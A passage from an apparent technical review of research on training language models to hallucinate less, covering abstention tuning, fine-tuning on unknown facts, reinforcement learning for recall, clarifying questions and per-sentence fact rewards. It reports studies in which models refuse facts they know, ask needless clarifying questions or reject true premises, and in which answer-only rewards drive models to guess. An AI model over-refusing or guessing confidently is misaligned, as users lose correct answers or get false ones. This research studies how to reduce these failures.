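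The recipe sorts questions only by whether the model answers correctly, whatever the cause of an error. Suppose the correct answer is Oasis, and the model gives The Clash a probability of 45% and Oasis 40%. Greedy decoding returns The Clash, so the target becomes "I don't know", even though the model can often produce the right name. An and colleagues point out that lucky guesses and badly formatted answers also get the wrong target. One stricter version samples ten answers per question and keeps only the questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong.

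Their own method, GeoDe, trains a linear probe to predict from hidden states whether the model will answer correctly. It then measures how far each question lies from the probe's dividing line:

d = |w · h + b| / ‖w‖,

where h is the hidden state and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. GeoDe fine-tunes only on the quarter of questions farthest from the line. The researchers score models on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines answering what the model knows with declining what it doesn't. On TriviaQA, GeoDe raised this score from 74.4 under R-Tuning to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B, and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. The questions it drops probably include many facts that the model recalls only some of the time, so the training data contains few examples of how to handle them.

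Learned refusals can also depend on the prompt. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed that instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation.

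### Which errors the refusals reach

Cheang and colleagues tested whether refusals learned on one kind of error carry over to another. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered with unassociated errors, which barely depend on the person named in the question. The training data also included 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged. The tuned model refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It also refused 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, which draw on what the model has stored about the person, and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly.

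The last two figures are nearly equal, so the training did not teach the model to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. If the same rates held for all 12,293 questions in the study, the model would refuse about 6,450 of the 8,787 questions it had answered wrongly and about 1,030 of the 3,506 it had answered correctly. Associated errors would rise from 16% of all errors to 43% of the remaining ones.

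After fine-tuning on 1,000 associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states, which are similar across unassociated errors but vary from person to person in associated ones, so the associated errors give the model no common pattern to learn. A larger training set might still help. Neither kind of error has a single cause, so some of the refused unassociated errors may involve facts the model has stored.

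### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

The other choice is to teach the missing facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed how this can backfire. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is. To test what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of sample questions and collected 170 answers to each. They counted a fact as unknown if none of those answers was right.

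They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on facts that appeared in none of them. A larger share of unknown facts lowered accuracy. The study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. The effect depended on how long training ran, because the model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had almost no effect on accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts, and accuracy fell more when their share was larger.

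A simple formula fits the results:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 0.5 × 8.3 ≈ 4.2 percentage points. When the model was trained on such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of fact absent from the training set, though the coefficient there was only −3.0.

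In the extreme case, the training set contained only unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions it had known best before training, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts.

### Why new facts damage old ones

A model might lose old facts because it has run out of capacity, because it has learned to guess, or because the new facts interfere with similar old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They first repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

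| What training changed | New facts learned | Other known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward networks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

They then taught the model invented places, such as "Bergadena" in Greece. Some names combined pieces of real city names, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. If the model had lacked room to store more facts, both kinds of name should have caused similar damage.

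Two more sets of names fell in between. The four sets, with 10,000 facts each, had average similarities to real cities of 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71 in the model's hidden states before training. Accuracy on real places fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the same order.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each fact links the hidden state of a name to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan:

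change for Milan ≈ (strength of the update towards Greece) × (overlap between Bergadena and Milan).

The overlap is the dot product of the two names' hidden states. If enough such changes add up, the model scores Greece above Italy and gives the wrong country for Milan. The account predicts which names do more harm, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not predict how much.

These results also suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation, since the codes were just as unknown as the invented names. But the experiment doesn't rule guessing out, because a model could learn to guess only for names that look like the ones it trained on.

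In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a birth year, and controlled which facts about them Qwen2.5-1.5B had already learned. They then fine-tuned the model on questions in which every fact about one attribute was new. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it had already learned about. Its attention to the person's name also fell, and it relied more on the surrounding words. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, whereas Kaplan and colleagues traced it to similar names, so both kinds of similarity could matter.

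### Limiting the damage

The simplest protections are to stop training early or to remove the unknown facts from the data. If the developer only wants to teach a style of answering, training the attention parameters alone also works, as the table shows.

A developer who does want the model to learn new facts can use self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained on known and new facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy:

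loss = loss on the target answers + λ × (difference from the copy's token probabilities).

This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Penalising changes in the parameters themselves worked much less well. The result also held on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Attention-only training improved the model's replies somewhat less than the other two methods did.

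The order and mix of training examples also matter. Dang and colleagues found that including a small number of known facts near the end of training restored the model's attention to names and greatly reduced the errors. In their experiments, even a few new facts about an attribute did severe damage if the training set contained no known facts about that attribute, so a developer should include some known facts about each attribute the set covers.

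### How answer training teaches guessing

Those experiments measure how much a model forgets, but not what it does when asked about a fact it never learned. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stick to What You Know*, using Qwen3 4B and a public set of conversations written by volunteers.

They split each reply into separate claims and tested whether the untuned Qwen model could recall them. Another model wrote five questions about each claim, and Qwen answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known.

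The researchers then made three training sets from the same prompts. Each had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and the sets differed only in the share of known claims in their answers. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
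|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This is good evidence that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer even when it lacks the knowledge. However, the training sets also differed in the number of claims per answer, which the researchers didn't control, and they ran this test on only one base model.

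The more cautious first model gave 37% fewer supported claims than the second. Some factuality scores don't reflect this loss. In the main comparison, the researchers' method for removing unknown claims raised an average factuality score on the biographies from 34 to 76. That score counts every refusal as fully correct, and the model refused 252 of the 500 requests. The biographies it did write averaged about 52.

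### Why a fact needs many restatements

Kaplan and colleagues report that a model learned 94.6% of the new facts, meaning that it could answer the questions it was trained on. A model can do that by memorising one string of words, and may still fail when a user phrases the question differently.

Suppose the training text states only once that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Training on that sentence makes "Boardwalk" more probable after the same wording, but the change may depend on the phrasing as much as on the band. If a biography, an interview and a history of Manchester all mention the gig in different words, each one strengthens the link between the band and the club, while links to a particular phrase get little support.

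Davidson and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, because models usually needed more exposures to produce an invented fact than to recognise it. Repetition may also protect a fact later. In Kaplan and colleagues' memory model, a fact survives if its answer leads the alternatives by enough, and more training on the fact should widen that lead.

Becker and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, because reliable learning takes a lot of evidence and fine-tuning sets are small. They think continued pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting ordinary text, is better suited. A developer with only one document about a fact could have another model rewrite the document in different wordings, orders and formats, then check the rewrites for new errors before training on them.

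Retrieval avoids the training problem by finding a relevant document and adding it to the prompt. It changes no parameters, so it can't damage stored facts, and the developer can update the documents when the world changes. It works only if the search finds a document with the answer and the model uses it. A model may also need to learn when to decline even though it has documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model to do this, using examples with both helpful and unhelpful documents and a refusal as the target when the model doesn't know the answer.

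### Practising recall with questions

An unretrieved fact was already in the training text, so the developer can present it in the form that users will ask for. A program can choose a fact from a passage and write questions about it. Calderon and colleagues generated the direct and reversed questions in WikiProfile this way, and used web search to reject any with more than one answer. They used the questions for testing, but a developer could use the same steps to produce training data.

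Such training would help with the many facts that no training question mentions only if it improved recall in general, not just recall of the facts it covers. The 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues found some evidence of a general improvement. They identified partly known facts, which PaLM 2-S got right with some sets of sample questions but not others. The model correctly answered 60.1% of new questions about partly known facts after fine-tuning on well-known facts, and 69.9% after fine-tuning on partly known facts instead, with almost no loss on well-known facts. Practice on facts that the model recalls unreliably therefore seems more useful than practice on facts it always gets right.

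Reversed statements help a model answer questions that run against the order of the training text. From "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", a program can produce "The Boardwalk hosted the first gig by Oasis". How much reversed text a developer needs depends on which explanation of the reversal curse is right. If the model stores the link in one direction only, every fact needs its own reversed statement. If Calderon and colleagues are right that the model holds both directions and has trouble only with producing the answer, practice on some reversed facts should help with others. A developer could test this by training on reversed statements for half of a set of facts and asking the model reversed questions about the other half.

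### Rewarding correct recall

Reinforcement learning doesn't show the model a target answer. The model makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question eight times and correctly names Oasis twice. Each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer earns 0. The average is 0.25, so the two correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

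In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) applied this to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that thinks before answering. They trained it on TriviaQA, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a longer answer that contained the right one. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the original model's successful thinking and answers.

| Correct answers | Before | Fine-tuned on its own successes | Reinforcement learning |
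|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

HotpotQA questions require combining two or more facts. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that also need several facts, rose from 71.5% to 74.5%. The gain on SimpleQA was too small to distinguish from chance.

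The model's thinking didn't become clearly better. Its average length grew from 94 tokens to 107, and where training had corrected an error, the right answer often just appeared earlier. Ma and Hewitt note that the model sometimes seems to guess more accurately after thinking briefly. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it can reinforce thinking that contains false facts but happens to reach the right answer. In their 2026 study of thinking, Gekhman and colleagues suggest that developers could also reward the thinking itself.

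### Recall without thinking

*Beyond Reasoning* tests the same idea with thinking switched off. The researchers removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data, so a correct answer had to come from what the model already held or from a guess. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions | Before | Fine-tuned on correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
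| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B improved similarly. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B from 34.6% to 49.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning helped on some datasets, but never as much as reinforcement learning. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model brought only small gains.

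Training corrected a larger share of errors on questions the model had answered correctly more often beforehand. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Training corrected about 84% of the errors where at least 65 of those answers had been right, and about 52% where 9 to 16 had been right. It still corrected 6–13% where none had been right.

Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 attempts were also the best training material. Training on them alone brought 83% of the full improvement, compared with 31% for questions that the model usually got right. In the 2024 fine-tuning study, by contrast, the harmful facts were those that the model never got right in 170 attempts. The training method probably explains the difference. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards the answer whether or not the model has stored the fact, whereas reinforcement learning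 strengthens only answers that the model produces itself. If a fact is missing and the model never guesses it, training on the question has no effect.

Some of the improvement may come from the model learning which reading or level of detail the answer key uses, rather than from better recall. The largest gains were on Natural Questions, where many questions are ambiguous. The model may also have become better at guessing. A tester could check for this by asking about events after the model's training data ends, since better recall can't raise accuracy on those questions.

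### Keeping "I don't know" alive

A reward given only for correct answers treats "I don't know" as an error, so it encourages guessing, as ordinary grading does. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that this reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero. *KARL* (2026) finds that it raised accuracy but eliminated abstention, leaving a high rate of hallucination.

*TruthRL* instead gives abstention a reward of 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a model abstains once and answers wrongly once, the average reward is −0.5, so abstaining has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong answer −0.5. A correct attempt still earns more than abstaining. Models trained with this reward continued to abstain at a meaningful rate.

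*REIN* (2026) uses the group of attempts as a rough diagnosis. If any attempt is correct, it rewards the model for answering correctly and penalizes it for abstaining. If none is correct, it rewards "I don't know". The researchers acknowledge that the diagnosis depends on the number of attempts. A model that recalls a stored fact 10% of the time would fail all eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%, and *REIN* would then reward it for abstaining.

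That risk is greatest for the rarely recalled facts that proved most valuable in *Beyond Reasoning*, so it may be better to improve recall before teaching abstention. *KARL* follows this order, first exploring what the model can answer and then adjusting when the model abstains.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a developer has 100 wrong answers, 40 about missing facts and 60 about unretrieved ones. Abstention training turns 80% of the errors it targets into "I don't know", whatever their cause. Recall training corrects half of the answers about unretrieved facts and, by luck, one of the 40 about missing facts. These rates are invented, but the 80% and the half are close to results reported above. The table shows what happens to the 100 answers.

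| Diagnosis and training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error sorted correctly | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| The two labels swapped | 1 | 48 | 51 |
| All 100 labelled "missing" | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| All 100 labelled "unretrieved" | 31 | 0 | 69 |
| Sorted correctly, then abstention training for unretrieved facts that are still wrong | 30 | 56 | 14 |

Swapping the labels loses nearly all the correct answers, because the model learns to decline questions about facts it has stored and to guess at facts it lacks. Labelling everything "missing" leaves fewer wrong answers than sorting correctly, so a developer who counts only hallucinations would prefer the wrong diagnosis. The last row has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. None of the rows includes damage to answers that were right before training.

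No published study seems to have sorted facts by the cause of the error and then compared training with matched and mismatched remedies. Gekhman and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they fine-tuned a model on the same unknown facts with either the correct answers or "I don't know" as the targets. At the best stopping point, the model trained on correct answers was right on 43.0% of all test questions and wrong on 57.0%. The model trained to say "I don't know" answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% right and 22% wrong overall. But the experiment had no separate group of unretrieved facts.

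A full comparison would need four copies of one model, one for each combination of training method (abstention or recall) and fact type (missing or unretrieved). The researchers would take missing facts from events after the model's training data ends, and unretrieved facts from Wikipedia passages that the model can complete but can't answer questions about. They would then test all four copies on new facts of both types and on questions that the model answered correctly before this training.

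## Training for misread questions and snowballed errors

A model that misreads a question, or builds on its own mistake, has often learned the fact it needed. Teaching it that Oasis first played at the Manchester Boardwalk doesn't help if it misreads the question as being about Sheffield. Teaching it to say "I don't know" would make it withhold an answer it could have given. Training for these two causes tries to change how the model reaches an answer, for example by teaching it to ask what the user means or to check its own statements.

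### Rewarding a question by the answer it leads to

In post-training, people usually compare single replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages clarifying questions, because a complete answer looks better than a question even when it rests on a guess about the user's meaning. Their method lets the conversation continue before scoring it:

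1. Take a question with several accepted answers from Natural Questions or AmbigQA, and treat each answer as the one a different user wanted.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a second model play each user and reply to each clarifying question.
4. Let the first model answer again, using the reply.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If it ties with the direct answer, prefer the direct answer.

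The question "Do you mean the club in Manchester or the one in Sheffield?" could satisfy both users who ask the Boardwalk question, while the answer "The Clash" satisfies only one. Training then makes the better of two replies more likely and the other less likely.

The researchers tested the method on 1,960 AmbigQA questions and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it always answered directly and 31.5 after fine-tuning on examples of clarifying questions. Scoring clarifying questions by the conversations they led to raised this to 36.5. A reward model trained on ratings of single replies gave 30.9, no better than fine-tuning on the examples alone.

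Some of the gain probably doesn't come from correcting misreadings. On questions with only one reading, asking a clarifying question first raised F1 from 31.2 to 42.9, about as much as on ambiguous ones (19.2 to 31.7). The simulated user has access to the right answer, so its reply can narrow the choice even without stating the answer. A real user who wants to know which band played at the Boardwalk can't give such hints. Tests with people avoid this problem, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes them. Its training examples come from complete requests with some details withheld.

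The version of Llama 3 that always asked also doubled the number of turns. Another version, which could choose whether to ask, asked on 57% of questions and scored 29.1. The choice was hard to learn. With Llama 2, the decision to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions at the same rate. The model did better at answering directly when the question was clear and its answer was right (61.9% against 55.4%).

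### Learning when to ask

Later methods reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, using GPT-4o as a simulated user who knows the intended meaning. The model earns reward for its final answer and for how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without the reply).

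A frozen copy of the model computes both probabilities, so the measure doesn't shift during training. If the reply "Manchester" raises the probability of "Oasis" from 40% to 90%, the gain is log(0.9/0.4) ≈ 0.81. The model also gets a bonus of 0.3 for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one.

The main test used questions about financial tables, such as a question about an amount with the year left out. Here F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

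| Qwen2.5 7B | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompt that makes it ask every time | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt that lets it choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

With prompting, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, and only reinforcement learning reversed this. But only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the last row, the model would ask for clarification on ambiguous questions in 0.16 × 0.873 ≈ 14% of all cases and on clear ones in 0.84 × 0.260 ≈ 22%, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be needless.

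The tables supply the facts, so this test provides little evidence about closed-book questions. On a sample of 500 questions from AmbigQA's open-domain set, exact matches rose from 10.9% after fine-tuning to 51.1% after reinforcement learning. The reward for gain has the same weakness as the earlier method, because a reply that hints at the answer gets as much reward as one that clears up the meaning.

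Supervised fine-tuning can work better than reinforcement learning. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studied conversations in which a user refers to an object without making clear which one. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that needed none, and failed to ask one in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as offering to add an item to the cart. After supervised fine-tuning, it stopped asking questions at the right point in 89% of conversations that needed two questions and 67% of those that needed three. The figures for ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method, were 65% and 34%. Supervised fine-tuning may have the advantage when its examples show the model exactly how many questions to ask.

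A model can also cover both readings without asking, as in "Oasis, if you mean the Manchester club, or The Clash, if you mean the one in Sheffield." In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), an assistant practises with a simulated user and can either ask a clarifying question or give several answers at once. When there are only two readings, a longer answer is less trouble for the user than another turn, but a question with ten readings still needs clarification.

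### Correcting false premises

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) made training examples from questions with known answers. To create questions with missing details, a language model removed or blurred some information and listed what it had removed. To create questions with false premises, it kept the original information, added confident false claims and listed those. A judge model then compared each reply with the list. A clarifying question earned 1 point if it covered every item, 0.8 if it covered some and −0.8 if it covered none. Answering too early earned −2 points. The final answer earned 1 point if right and −1 if wrong.

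They trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one for each kind of fault, and tested both on 400 conversations with false claims.

| | Corrected every false claim | Right answer | Asked a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 44.3% | 0.8% |
| Trained on missing details | 64.1% | 62.8% | 21.0% |
| Trained on false claims | 89.4% | 54.8% | 46.3% |

The copy trained on false claims corrected the most but gave fewer right answers than the other copy. It may have run out of turns, since each conversation allowed only three. Training on missing details clearly carried over to false claims, so a developer may not need a separate training set for every form of misreading.

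After training on false claims, the 7B model scored 99.2% on ordinary medical exam questions, compared with 65.3% before training and 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a high score may mean that the training data overlapped with the exam. The exam also supplied a quarter of the test conversations, so any overlap could have inflated these gains.

All 400 conversations contained a false claim, so this test can't show how often the model would reject a true one. Wang and colleagues measured both. They compared ordinary answering with methods that check premises, including special prompts and fine-tuning on a mix of sound and false-premise questions. In almost every setting, methods that did better on false premises did worse on sound ones. They scored replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by their estimate that 13% of real questions have a false premise:

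overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on sound premises.

A gain of 2 points on questions with false premises adds only 0.26 to the overall score, so a loss of 0.3 points on questions with sound premises cancels it. Ordinary answering did best by this measure. The weights treat errors on both kinds of question as equally harmful, which may be wrong in medicine, where accepting a false premise could be dangerous.

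The weak part was checking whether a premise is true. With thinking turned on, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 78% of true premises about cancer, up from 67% with it off. Training a model to challenge premises without improving its knowledge of the subject will probably make it challenge true ones too.

### Checking every condition

For training on missing conditions, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, started with maths and logic problems that had a single answer. A language model mapped which conditions the answer depended on, then removed or blurred one of them. This produced 120,000 problems that look complete but have no unique answer. The rewards were:

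- 1.0 for asking for the missing condition
- 0.6 for an answer that depends on the unknown, such as a formula
- 0.3 for declining to answer
- −0.3 for stating an assumption and answering anyway
- −1.0 for inventing the missing information without saying so.

On 274 new problems of this kind, scored by the same order of preference, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 22.8 to 51.7. The score of a copy rewarded only for right answers to complete problems fell to 8.7. The model lost more of its ordinary ability when the training set contained more incomplete problems. In a smaller experiment, raising their share from 10% to 50% increased the score on incomplete problems from 28.3 to 53.2, but lowered accuracy on school maths from 92.5% to 82.1%.

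This teaches a model to notice a missing condition, but the model that listed Magellan among explorers from Spain ignored a condition that was in the question. A judge could use a checklist for that problem too, checking each explorer's country of origin and voyage separately and giving full reward only if everyone on the list met both conditions. The judge should also check that the list contains three names, because otherwise the model could score well by leaving out the difficult ones.

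### Restating the question instead of training

A developer could skip the training and tell the model to restate every question before answering. This adds only a sentence or so to each reply. It also shows which reading the model chose, so a user who sees "the Boardwalk in Sheffield" and meant something else can correct it at once.

The closest tests give mixed results. One of the methods Wang and colleagues compared turns the question into a statement and then checks its premises, but it had the same difficulty checking true premises. When Tong and colleagues prompted a model to express its uncertainty, it scored 9.6 on their incomplete problems, compared with the 51.7 they reached with training.

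A more specific instruction worked much better in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025). The researchers added false claims to questions that GPT-4o mini could otherwise answer. The model tried to correct the claim 9.25% of the time by default, 94.25% when told to make corrections, and 100% after fine-tuning on examples that correct false claims in the first step. Its corrections were most accurate, at about 80%, when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the instruction. Fine-tuning slightly reduced accuracy on questions without false claims.

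The instruction specified the exact fault that every test question contained. Developers rarely know the fault in advance, and the same instruction could lead a model to make many false corrections when the questions are sound. Training offers more scope to teach a model when to act, but the needless questions that models asked in the earlier experiments show that they often learn this imperfectly.

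Restating the question can also start a chain of errors. Once the model has written "the Boardwalk in Sheffield", it will tend to stay consistent with that reading, even if the user meant something else. Restating also does little for a model that notices a condition and then ignores it. It seems best suited to ambiguous names in conversations where the user can reply. To compare it fairly with training, researchers would have real users ask the same mix of clear and ambiguous questions under both methods, then count the answers that match what the user meant, the extra words and the extra turns.

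### Thinking first and rewarding true facts

The first step against snowballing is to stop the model from committing to an answer in its opening word. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, do this with a format reward, which gives 1 point if the reply contains a block of thinking followed by an answer, and −1 otherwise. A model can still commit to a wrong answer early in its thinking, so they also reward the facts stated there. GPT-4o mini splits the thinking into single claims and checks them against a collection of reference texts:

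fact reward = supported claims / all claims.

The model earns 2 points for a correct final answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. After training, a 7B reasoning model got 57.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions wrong, down from 78.0%. Ren and colleagues also trained copies of the model without some of the rewards. The last column below is the percentage left after subtracting wrong answers and refusals.

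| What the training rewarded | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and true facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, but with a penalty for declining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

None of these rewards led the model to give more right answers. It made fewer errors only by declining more often, which it did only when the reward for the final answer included a point for declining. Rewarding true facts without that point made errors more common. Adding the fact reward to the other two changed only nine wrong answers, which could be chance. On a Chinese version of the test, adding it raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

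Ren and colleagues conclude that supervising the facts in a model's thinking is more robust than optimising only the final answer. Their comparison doesn't support this for wrong answers, although the facts in the thinking became more accurate during training. The test also leaves little room for correcting snowballed errors, because the model answered only about 2% of the questions correctly and so probably lacked most of the facts.

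### Giving each sentence its own reward

The fact reward above is a single score for the whole reply, so a false sentence in a mostly accurate reply still becomes more likely. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, use a more targeted method. A program compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages about the question, and gives it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is

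R = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score.

Training then treats each sentence separately. Suppose a reply that names Oasis scores 0.75 standard deviations above its group's average, which gives it an advantage of 0.75. If the reply also says, falsely, that the Boardwalk opened in the 1970s, the tokens of that sentence get −0.75 while the rest keep 0.75. In a reply that names The Clash and has an advantage of −0.25, a true sentence about the club's location gets 0.25. The model can therefore learn from the true sentences in a reply that ends with a wrong answer.

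They trained on 2,000 questions that require several facts and 8,000 maths problems. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, where a model must pick the correct answer from two, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on school maths.

The base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of these gains may come from learning how to respond at all. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. On HaluEval and a set of harder maths problems, the full method beat both training on final answers alone and training on the combined reward without treating sentences separately. Its replies were about as long as those from ordinary training but contained more accurate reasoning. The study didn't check whether the errors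 that disappeared were snowballed ones.

Step rewards need a rule for sentences that follow from an error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels the first wrong step and every later step as bad, which suits a model meant to find the first error. If a developer used the same rule to train a model to answer questions, the rule would also penalise any sentence that retracts the error. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise unsupported steps but preserve valid partial reasoning. They report fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy.

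Rewarding a model for accuracy alone can also make its answers less detailed or less relevant, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports for models rewarded directly with a factuality score. A reward that combined accuracy, detail and relevance reduced the hallucination rate on long answers by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the answers became 23% more detailed.

### Learning to retract an error

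A developer can build training examples of retraction from the replacement test. The developer cuts a reply after its first false sentence, adds a correction such as "That date is wrong; the club opened in the mid-1980s", and continues with true text. The training loss should include only the tokens from the correction onwards, because training on the false sentence would make the model more likely to produce it.

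The false sentences should come from the model itself, because practice on planted mistakes didn't reliably help the small models that Nam and colleagues studied correct their own mistakes. The experiment with GPT-4o mini has the same limitation, since the user supplied the false claim.

Expressions of doubt make poor training targets, because models already use them often when they go wrong. In Lu and colleagues' audit of reasoning about internet protocols, chains that led to wrong answers contained phrases like "but wait" 28 times on average, compared with 13 in chains that led to right ones. The chains with wrong answers were longer, but they also contained about 60% more such phrases per token. A reward should therefore depend on whether the next claim is true, regardless of how careful the model sounds.

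The same audit suggests that preventing errors matters more than retracting them. In chains that ended in wrong answers to ordinary questions, the models made almost seven false claims per chain and corrected or rejected 54% of them. In chains that ended in right answers, they made fewer than one per chain and corrected or rejected only about a quarter. The wrong-answer chains were therefore left with more false claims, despite their higher correction rate. Some of the errors left in the right-answer chains may not have affected the answer.

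### When longer reasoning repairs errors

In the 2023 study that named snowballing, the model could often check its own claims, and reasoning step by step removed most of the errors. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, thinking stopped earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy. In both cases, the model had what it needed to get the steps right.

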